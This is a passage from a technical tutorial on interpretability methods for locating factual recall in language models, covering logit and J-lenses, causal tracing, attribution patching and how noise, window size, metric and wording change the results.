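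It is also unclear how well the J-lens works on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, the task on which Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens weakest. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to explain. The replication used at most 150 text sequences and did not test for intermediate concepts. Testing for them in GPT-2 would be useful, since much of the research on locating facts uses that model.

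### Do facts appear only in the last layer?

Gao (2026) reports in *MechLens* that, depending on the model, 26.8% to 93.4% of correct answers never enter the logit lens's top ten at an intermediate layer. Gao concludes that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly at the end of the network. If so, lens curves for facts would show almost no signal until the last layer.

The experiment used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For each question, Gao recorded the first layer at which the first token of the correct answer ranked in the top ten. If the token never ranked that high at an intermediate layer, Gao recorded the last layer, so answers that appear only at the last layer are recorded the same way as answers that never appear.

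This is a serious problem because the models often do not favor the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B, for which Gao reports a rate of 85.9%, chose the true option on only about 22% of the questions in multiple-choice form. In addition, TruthfulQA answers are often whole sentences, so the first token may be a word like "The" or "No", whose rank is weak evidence about the fact.

Gao's control task, in which the models classified the sentiment of film reviews, has the same ambiguity. The table gives the share of answers coded as appearing at the last layer or never.

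| Model | Factual questions | Sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.8% | 2.0% |

Gao takes the low rates for Qwen and Mistral as evidence that late emergence is specific to facts, and excludes Pythia and Gemma because they could not do the sentiment task without examples. But their 100% rates on that task show that the measure does not distinguish a model that has no answer from one whose answer emerges late. Pythia and Gemma also have the highest rates on the factual questions.

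To rule out a misreading by the logit lens, Gao repeated the test with a tuned lens on Qwen2.5-7B and got almost the same rate, 85.7%. However, the two lenses gave the same layer for only 74.9% of the questions. If each lens had assigned the last-layer code to about 86% of questions at random, they would have agreed on it for about 74%. The lenses therefore agree on which answers are late barely more often than chance. For the remaining answers, Gao's averages imply that the correct token appeared around layer 23 with the logit lens and around layer 8 with the tuned lens.

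Wrong answers cannot fully explain these results, because Mistral-7B was no more accurate than Qwen on the multiple-choice version, yet far more of its answers appeared early. Gao suggests that Mistral's attention design is responsible but did not test this separately. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also cut Qwen's rate from 85.9% to 37.3%. So the way a model has learned to respond seems to affect the measure a great deal.

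The results show that the logit lens often doesn't detect the correct answers to these questions before the last layer. To show that facts emerge in that layer, the analysis would have to include only questions for which the correct answer ranks highly in the model's final output.

### Telling a misreading from a missing signal

When "Paris" is absent from a layer's readings, the following checks help to find out why. They start with the cheapest.

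1. Confirm that the model's final output favors "Paris". If it does not, no lens can show when the answer emerged.
2. Test the code for a corrected lens by replacing its matrix with the identity and any added vector with zero. The readings should then match the logit lens. The GPT-2 replication ran this test for the J-lens and found no difference at all.
3. Look at the top tokens for many unrelated prompts. If they are mostly copies of the input or the same few common words, the lens is not decoding that layer properly. In the GPT-2 replication, a simplified J-lens seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all of them generic filler.
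4. Run a matched prompt, such as one about the Colosseum, and compare the logit of "Paris" at the same layer and position. A bias that affects both prompts equally will largely cancel out in the difference. If the difference is clearly positive, the state contains something that favors "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, even if other tokens rank higher.
5. Try a corrected lens. If the J-lens finds "Paris" where the logit lens does not, a mismatch in format is a likely explanation. If only the tuned lens finds it, the lens may be anticipating later layers.
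6. If no lens finds "Paris", copy the state into the Colosseum prompt and let the model finish. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the state carries information that identifies the right city, in a form that the later layers can use. Lincroft and colleagues saw this happen at "Tower" when the lens ranked "Paris" only third.

The fifth check is that the lens should be fitted to the exact version of the model under study, because, as *U-Space* (2026) notes, an average Jacobian is specific to one set of weights. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied language models that give in to a majority, including Google's Gemma. The available J-lens for Gemma came from the base model, so the researchers fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned version, using 100 text sequences. They also dropped any token shared by two competing answers and left the last layer out of their comparisons, because the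 logit lens and the J-lens are identical there.

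## Running a causal trace

Copying a state from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt is an example of activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run and measures the change in the output. Causal tracing does this for every state in turn, using a single prompt and a damaged version of it in which random noise obscures the subject.

### The procedure

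For "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the steps are:

1. Confirm that the model's top prediction is "Paris". Otherwise there is no correct answer to restore.
2. Clean run: run the model normally, save the hidden state at every token and layer, and record the probability of "Paris".
3. Corrupted run: add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, "Eiffel" and "Tower", and record the probability again.
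4. Restored run: repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but overwrite the hidden state at one token and one layer with its clean value. Let the later layers run as usual and record the probability.
5. Repeat step 4 for every token and layer.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh noise and average the results.

Meng and colleagues draw the noise from a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings, and use ten draws per prompt. Weak noise leaves the answer almost intact, so the restored runs have little to recover.

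The total effect (TE) is the probability lost to the noise. The indirect effect (IE) of the state at token i and layer l is the probability regained by restoring that state:

TE = P_clean − P_corrupted

IE(i, l) = P_restored(i, l) − P_corrupted

Averaging the total and indirect effects over many facts gives the average total effect (ATE) and the average indirect effect (AIE). Because prompts differ in length, researchers group token positions by role, such as "last subject token" and "last token of the prompt", before averaging.

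### A worked trace

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. Restoring the state at "Tower" after layer 15 raises the probability to 0.52. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, and the indirect effect is 0.52 − 0.10 = 0.42. Restoring the state therefore recovers 0.42 / 0.70 = 60% of the lost probability.

A few more cells from the same hypothetical trace, in a model whose 48 layers are numbered 0 to 47, might look like this:

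| Restored state | Probability of "Paris" | Indirect effect | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The", any layer | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| "Tower", layer 15 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 60% |
| "Tower", layer 47 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| "of", layer 15 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 4% |
| "of", layer 47 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 100% |

Three of these rows must have these results in any transformer, so they are good tests of the code. The first "The" comes before the subject, so the noise never reaches it. The last layer's state at "of" fully determines the answer there, so the last layer's state at "Tower" cannot affect it.

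The shares in the last column add up to more than 100% because the states carry some of the same information. Information that passes from "Tower" to "of" counts toward both tokens' shares.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report the share of lost probability that is recovered instead of the raw gain, because the amount lost to noise varies widely between models. They compute this share for each fact and then average. This makes models easier to compare, but it can give too much weight to facts that lose little probability. If noise lowers a fact's probability by only 0.01, a gain of 0.01 counts as full recovery.

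The share also depends on the measure. Computed from log-probabilities, the same trace gives 79% instead of 60%.

### What Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. They started with templates from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements they had built, and let the model continue each text by always picking the most probable token. They kept a text if the correct answer appeared before any other capitalized word, and used everything up to the answer as the prompt. The correct token was therefore the model's first choice on these prompts, but its probability averaged only 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject lowered this average to 8.47%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

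Restoring single hidden states revealed two places with large effects. The "late site" is at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, where the model is about to produce its answer. The "early site" is at the last subject token in the middle layers, and its average indirect effect peaks at 8.7 points at layer 15. That is nearly half of the total effect, from one vector at a position where the model has not yet seen the question. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for this peak, which would be a gain of only about 6.5 points. The early site stands out with either figure.)

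They then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single sub-layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. A peak "at layer 17" in these maps therefore refers to layers 13 to 22, and the maps can change with the window size.

| What they restored | Position | Peak layer | Average indirect effect (points) |
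|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | not given | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token | 32 | about 8.0 |

The last figure comes from subtracting the corrupted probability from the restored probability of 16.5%.

These averages hide differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, restoring one state brought the probability to 19.5% on average. Restoring the best run of ten MLP outputs for each fact brought it to 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. Some increase is inevitable, since the highest value across layers is always at least as large as the value at a fixed layer. But the increase is also consistent with the traces of individual facts, which do not all peak in the same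 place.

In some of those traces, the last subject token hardly matters. For "Windows Media Player", the important state was at "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was at "Mitsubishi". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, GPT-2 XL seemed to rely mainly on "Madame", which suggests that the answer came from the French title and not from a stored fact about her. A correct answer does not guarantee that the model has stored the fact, so individual traces are worth checking before averaging them.

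### Freezing the MLPs

A restored state affects everything computed from it, including the later MLPs at the same token. To find out how much those MLPs matter, Meng and colleagues repeated the trace with their outputs frozen:

1. During the corrupted run, save the output of every MLP at the last subject token.
2. Restore a clean hidden state at that token, as before.
3. Force the later MLPs at that token to give their saved, corrupted outputs, so that they cannot respond to the restored state.
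4. Compare the indirect effect with the one from the normal trace.

With the MLPs frozen, restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This suggests that the low-layer state at "Tower" identifies the Eiffel Tower, the middle-layer MLPs use that state to retrieve facts about it, and higher-layer states already contain the result. Freezing the attention outputs at that token instead produced no similar drop. In both versions, attention at later positions could still read from "Tower".

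The frozen MLPs may also contribute to the drop by adding outputs computed from a noisy subject. A state restored at layer 5 has many more of them after it than one restored at layer 30. Li and Janson distinguish between deleting information and "spoofing", which means inserting false or conflicting information, and the frozen outputs may do both. The attention test partly controls for this because it also adds corrupted outputs, but the MLP outputs carry more of the effect at this position and could interfere more.

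### What they inferred

Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these results that middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the last subject token and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP could store a given fact equally well.

The traces are stronger evidence for the hypothesis than for this conjecture. They show that MLP outputs in a range of middle layers help restore the answer, but they don't test whether those layers are interchangeable.

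Similar early and late sites appeared in GPT-2 medium and large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though attention in the first few layers played a larger role at the last subject token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. In GPT-NeoX, restoring states before that token made the correct answer less likely on average, so a plot of the trace needs a color scale that includes negative values.

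Park and Jo found both sites again in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also found them in LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. The effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. In all four models the early site depended mainly on MLPs, though early attention also contributed in Qwen and Dream.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports instead that in Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. The two papers agree that early attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, but they disagree on whether it matters more than the MLPs. It is therefore safer to trace both sub-layers in a Qwen model than to assume the GPT-2 pattern.

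The same paper tested 100 prompts with single-token subjects. In all its models, the token right after the subject became more important, possibly because a single position leaves the model little room to build up information about the subject. Single-token subjects can also make the map misleading. If the noise falls on only one token, restoring that token's embedding removes all of the noise, so the map shows 100% recovery there regardless of where the model recalls the fact.

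### How to read the heat map

Researchers usually plot a trace as a grid with tokens on one axis and layers on the other, and color each cell by its indirect effect. A bright cell at "Tower", layer 15 means that restoring this one hidden state in an otherwise corrupted run recovered much of the correct answer's probability.

Restoring the state at layer 15 brings back everything the clean run had computed at that position up to that layer, so recovering the answer does not show that layer 15 itself produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize" even though the head is still corrupted, because the neuron's clean output already reflects what the head did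 in the clean run.

The same example shows how a trace can miss an essential component. The neuron needs both the head's output and the embedding of "Peace". If noise has damaged both, restoring only one has no effect, so the trace shows no effect for either. If two components each supply the answer independently, restoring either one works, so the trace shows an effect for both even though the model needs only one.

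A trace tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer "Paris", not whether it is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that researchers often call a patched site "the" mechanism for a behavior when other sites might work equally well. To test necessity, researchers do the reverse, putting a corrupted state into the clean run and checking whether "Paris" disappears.

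The reverse experiment can also mislead, because when one component is damaged, others partly compensate for it (self-repair). Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, a component whose removal lowers the logit of "Paris" by only 0.3 might have been contributing 1.0.

A dark cell can also mean that the noise didn't corrupt the relevant information. The words "city of" are the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so we learn little from the trace about how the model works out that the answer should be a city. To study that, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching between a prompt that asks for the city and one that asks for the country. The map also shows which states matter but not the routes between them. If an early site and a late site are both bright, the early one may feed the late one, but confirming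 this requires patching or blocking the connection between them.

### What a trace costs

Every cell needs its own forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output. If the Eiffel Tower prompt has 11 tokens, a map of GPT-2 XL's hidden states has 11 × 48 = 528 cells. With the clean and corrupted runs, that makes 530 forward passes for one noise draw and 5,291 for ten. Adding the MLP and attention maps brings the ten-draw total to 15,851. Making all three maps for 1,000 prompts of this length would take nearly 16 million passes.

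A causal trace is feasible for a small model and short prompts because each pass takes little compute and a graphics card can process many together. Smaller components and longer prompts require many more passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which is too many to test one by one.

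### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the model's gradients. For a state a and an output measure M, such as the logit difference, the estimate is

IE ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a

The first factor is how much patching would change each entry of the state. The second is the gradient, measured in the corrupted run, which gives the change in M per unit change in each entry. The estimated effect is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

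Attribution patching takes one clean forward pass, one corrupted forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every state together. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates how much compute this saves for GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads. A 100-token prompt has 120,000 combinations of head and position, and patching each one separately would take 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, or roughly 30,000 times less compute.

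The estimate is exact only if M changes linearly as the state moves from its corrupted to its clean value. In the worked trace, the probability of "Paris" rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Suppose the logit of "Paris" rose linearly as the state was restored, with all other logits fixed. The logit must then rise by 2.28 to take the probability from 0.10 to 0.52. At the starting point, the probability grows by 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 per unit of logit, so attribution patching predicts a gain of 0.09 × 2.28 ≈ 0.20. The true gain is 0.42. The prediction is too low because it uses only the gradient at the starting point, and the softmax curve gets steeper on the way up. Using the logit difference as the measure would remove the error in this example, but not the errors that arise inside the model.

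Nanda compared the estimates with real patches in GPT-2 small, on prompts where the model must choose between two names. The estimates matched well for the outputs of attention heads and for most layer outputs, but badly for the first MLP and for whole hidden states. Restoring a whole hidden state is a large change, and the normalization that follows is far from linear for large changes. This limits the estimates' use in causal tracing, whose main map consists of whole hidden states.

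Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching can miss an important component altogether:

- An attention weight may be close to 0 or 1 in the run where one takes the gradient. The curve is nearly flat there, so the estimate is close to zero, even if the patch would change the weight a lot.
- A component may raise the answer directly and lower it through later layers. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the estimated total far too small.

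Their improved version, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights to address the first problem. To address the second, it repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. They use the estimates only to decide which components to test first, and then actually patch the top candidates. This removes false positives, but a component that the estimate ranks too low may never be tested.

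### How large the errors are on factual prompts

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They write the true effect as

IE = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the state, g is the gradient, and H is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The first term is the attribution-patching estimate, and the second corrects it for curvature. In the "Paris" example, the correction raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.39, close to the true 0.42. Earlier fixes corrected only for the curvature at the component itself. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it.

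They tested attention heads and MLPs in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their error measure takes the five components with the largest true effects, averages the errors in their estimates, and divides by the range of true effects. On factual prompts the errors were large:

| Model | Attribution patching | With curvature correction | With correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
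| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |

On the task of choosing between two names, errors were only 15% to 22%, and the correction usually removed a much larger share of them. Attribution patching therefore seems especially inaccurate on factual recall, and the correction seems to help little there. The evidence is limited to 35 to 55 factual prompts per model. Zhang and Wang also replaced the token at a fixed position with a random one, whereas Meng and colleagues added noise.

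Attribution patching can rank components incorrectly even on the easier task. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 helps detect repeated names. It had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate. The head in layer 4 scored 1.32, above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. They recommend correcting just the flagged components. For a single head, patching directly seems simpler, since it gives the exact effect and takes one forward pass, while the correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes.

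In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) note that attribution patching tends to misestimate a given head's effect in the same direction across prompts of the same kind. They measured these errors with real patches on some prompts and used them to adjust each head's average estimate on new ones. In two Qwen models, this cut the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%. They project that the method saves more computation than the real patches require only after a few thousand prompts, so it suits large surveys better than the study of a single fact.

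The accuracy of attribution patching also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with real patching in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the estimated and real effects had a correlation of 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero. With any new model, it is reasonable to run real patches on a random sample of components as well as on the top-ranked ones, because only the random sample can reveal components that the estimates ranked too low. There is little reason to approximate when mapping hidden states on a short prompt, since running 530 forward passes is usually practical.

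## How noise, window size and wording change a trace

Meng and colleagues found the early site in GPT-2 XL by corrupting the subject with noise, restoring sub-layer outputs ten layers at a time, and measuring probability. They used any prompt that the model completed correctly. Other researchers have since varied these choices, often on the same model, and with some variations the early site shrinks, moves or disappears.

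### Noise or another subject

One can replace "Eiffel Tower" with another subject, such as "Colosseum", instead of adding noise to it. This gives an ordinary prompt with a different answer. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the effect had a clear peak near layer 16. When they swapped in a different subject instead, this peak hardly stood out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. Both methods also gave large effects in the first three layers, but Zhang and Nanda discount these because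 GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects the output on any task.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never arose in training. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". A few attention heads copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved normally and copied "John".

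Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. This recovered all of the logit difference in the swapped prompts but only 49% in the noisy ones. Noise can therefore make an important component look weak by disrupting the components that depend on it.

Swapping sometimes produces a higher peak than noise. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, though they do not conclude that noise inflates the factual results.

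Swapping one subject for another can reveal only the components that respond differently to the two. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so a component that recalls "landmark" may act the same in both runs and show no effect in the trace. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying a range of corrupted prompts, since each gives different information.

### Deletion and spoofing

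Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing also applies to corrupting the prompt. Spoofing can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or produce internal states unlike any that arose in training.

A trace is supposed to measure the effect of deletion, meaning what the model loses without information about the Eiffel Tower. A swap also spoofs the model by giving the corrupted run evidence for "Rome", which a restored state must outweigh. This may be one reason for the lower peak in Zhang and Nanda's experiment. Noise also spoofs the model, but less predictably.

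To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the subject's embeddings with a constant vector, which is the same for every subject and so carries no information about any of them. They train a separate constant for each component or window under test, to bring the restored run as close as possible to the clean run. In GPT-2 XL, they trained the constants on 60% of their facts and tested on the rest. The correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with a constant.

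The table shows the share of lost probability that they regained by restoring five attention layers at the last prompt token.

| Restored layers | With noise | With a trained constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average of windows centered on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The best window was about 3 times as effective as the middle layers with noise, and 25 times as effective with the constant. Noise may make the middle layers look useful because restoring them replaces a garbled output with a clean one, which helps even if those layers contribute little to the fact. Li and Janson fit each constant to favor the tested component as much as possible, which could account for some of the best window's rise to 42.6% but cannot explain the middle layers' fall to 1.7%.

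Another of their experiments supports swapping as an alternative that requires no training. They replaced the output of one component of GPT-2 small at a time on a task of choosing between two names. For the median component, the best constant did 17.7% as much damage as an output from a random prompt of the same kind, and 88.9% as much as an output from the same sentence with different names. Of the existing methods they tested, the matched swap therefore came closest to pure deletion.

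### How much noise

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested several noise levels on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. They restored the contribution of one expert and measured the logit difference on 128 facts. Noise is in standard deviations of the model's embeddings, and the last column is the third divided by the second.

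| Noise | Average loss of logit difference | Amount regained | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 8.0% |

The amount regained grew almost fivefold, but the share stayed close to 8%. Anyone comparing raw effects from two studies with different noise levels could mistake the larger amount for a real difference. This result comes from one expert in one model, with a single noise draw per fact, so other components may be more sensitive to the noise level.

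### Probability or logit difference

Zhang and Nanda also restored MLP outputs at every token position of the GPT-2 XL prompts. They summed the effects across layers at the last subject token, then divided that sum by the total for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last subject token appears more important than the middle ones.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
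|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the measure, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. So the last subject token's special importance in these experiments depends partly on the measure. This is probably because the softmax curve makes strong effects stand out more when the probability in the corrupted run is low.

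Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the worked trace, the corrupted run gave "Paris" a probability of 0.10, so restoring a state can lower that probability by at most 0.10, however strongly the state suppresses "Paris". Zhang and Nanda found this problem with a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses the correct name. After a swap, the average probability of that name was only 0.03, and the head's measured effect of −0.022 was too small to meet their detection threshold of about −0.027. They did detect the head when they used logit difference instead.

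Dividing by the corrupted probability can exaggerate a peak in the trace when that probability is tiny. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J used a measure of this kind. Zhang and Nanda reproduced its very sharp peak and found that it came mostly from dividing by a tiny number. Dividing by the total loss is safer, provided the loss is not itself close to zero.

The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's logit. Adding noise to a prompt does not supply a wrong answer the way swapping the prompt does, so Zhang and Nanda used the swapped prompt's answer for both methods.

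### One layer or several

Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Using noise to corrupt the input and probability to measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda compared the peak for a window of MLPs with the sum of the single-layer effects in the same window. The joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single MLPs produced only a weak peak around layer 15.

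One possible explanation is that restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from passing between the layers inside it. Another is that the layers do something together that none can do alone.

The softmax can produce a similar gap even if the layers don't interact. Suppose "Paris" starts with a probability of 0.10 and restoring each of two layers adds 1 to its logit. Restoring one layer raises the probability by 0.13, while restoring both raises it by 0.35, which is 1.33 times the sum of the separate gains. The softmax is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects across the settings tested, including those that measured logit difference, which doesn't depend on the softmax.

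Wide windows also make the map less precise. If only layer 15 matters, every ten-layer window containing it will show an effect, so the map has a plateau ten layers wide. A ten-layer window also covers a larger share of a shallower model, spanning 21% of GPT-2 XL but 36% of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, which Park and Jo traced with this window size.

A less disruptive corruption can make single layers informative. Using trained constants as the corruption, Li and Janson found that attention layers 30, 32 and 34 of GPT-2 XL each recovered over 8% of the lost probability at the last token, much more than any other layer. A five-layer window would hide that layers 31 and 33 matter less.

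### Recall, heuristics and guesses

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has learned this fact or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 prompts that earlier tracing work had treated as known facts. They judged that the model probably relied on such cues for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorized.

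They built new datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, with four kinds of prompts:

- Exact recall: the prediction is correct and stable across paraphrases, the subject is well known, and automatic filters find no obvious cue in the wording. "Stable" means that the answer is among the top three predictions for at least five paraphrases. Wikipedia page views serve as the measure of how well known a subject is.
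- Heuristics: the prediction is stable, but the subject is an invented name, so the model cannot have memorized anything about it.
- Guesswork: the prediction is of the right type, such as a city, but changes with the phrasing.
- Generic text: the prompt is a sentence from Wikipedia whose next word is not a fact.

They then ran causal traces with noise on 1,000 prompts of each kind. In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. Guesswork and generic text depended mainly on late layers at the last prompt token. No position stood out for heuristics. Results from the two Llama models supported the same conclusions.

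The average trace over a mixture of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts showed the familiar early site, although 67% of the prompts did not show it when traced separately. Averaging can therefore make it look as if a model recalls facts in the middle MLPs even if it answers most of the prompts another way.

These results support the original hypothesis for facts the model really knows. However, the 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 distinct facts, and Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some cues. Confidence could also explain part of the difference, because their results depended on how probable the predictions were. They suggest that exact-recall prompts may dominate the mixture because the model is more confident about them.

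Park and Jo found that confidence had a similar effect when they divided each model's facts into thirds by clean probability. In LLaMA-3-8B, the peak was 72.6% of the lost probability in the lowest third and 85.9% in the highest. In the diffusion model LLaDA, the peak rose from 17.7% to 31.0%. Confidence affected the peak's height but not its location. A fair comparison of recall with guesswork should therefore use prompts with similar clean probabilities.

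It is also unclear whether the peak for exact recall would still appear if the subject were swapped for another instead of corrupted with noise, because Saynova and colleagues used noise and Zhang and Nanda did not sort their facts by type.

### Three phrasings of one fact

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, and uses it to trace a few facts in GPT-2 XL under different wordings.

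| Prompt | Answer | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | Paris | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | Paris | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | Paris | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | Seattle | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | Seattle | 14 |

The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the clean states at "Tower" are identical. If the peaks are at this token, the move from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how later positions use those states or from chance differences in the noise, because the model retrieved the same information there in both prompts. Either way, the peak layer depends on the prompt as well as the fact.

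The wording affected the logit lens too. In the two Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" entered the top ten by layer 3, long before the layer the trace identified. Benz and colleagues attribute this early appearance to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle", because it disappeared when they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence. The trace for that third phrasing again pointed to layer 14.

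These are only a few examples, and Benz and colleagues say more research is needed. The layers still tended to fall in the same broad region, so a claim about a range of middle layers is much safer than one about a single layer.

### Other model families

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* traced 100 facts in each of 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In the restoration maps, early MLPs stood out for most GPT and Llama models, whereas Qwen models relied on early attention. The DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on another model's outputs, and each resembled the Qwen or Llama model it came from.

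A second test gave different results. In each model, it severed the attention and MLP layers where the restoration effects were most concentrated by freezing their outputs, as Meng and colleagues had done. The table shows how much of the indirect effect this removed.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
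| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

In Qwen, restoring early attention brought back the answer, but severing it had little effect. The paper attributes this to information's ability to bypass a severed attention layer by other routes. The paper gives more weight to a third test, which sets the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. Zeroing early attention this way in Qwen left far fewer subject-related tokens among the model's top 50.

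All three results would also make sense if early attention in Qwen helps to identify the subject and the MLPs then recall facts about it. Restoring the attention output would bring back the subject's identity, zeroing the output would remove it, and severing the MLPs would block the recall. In that case, Qwen would differ less from GPT-2 XL than the restoration map suggests.

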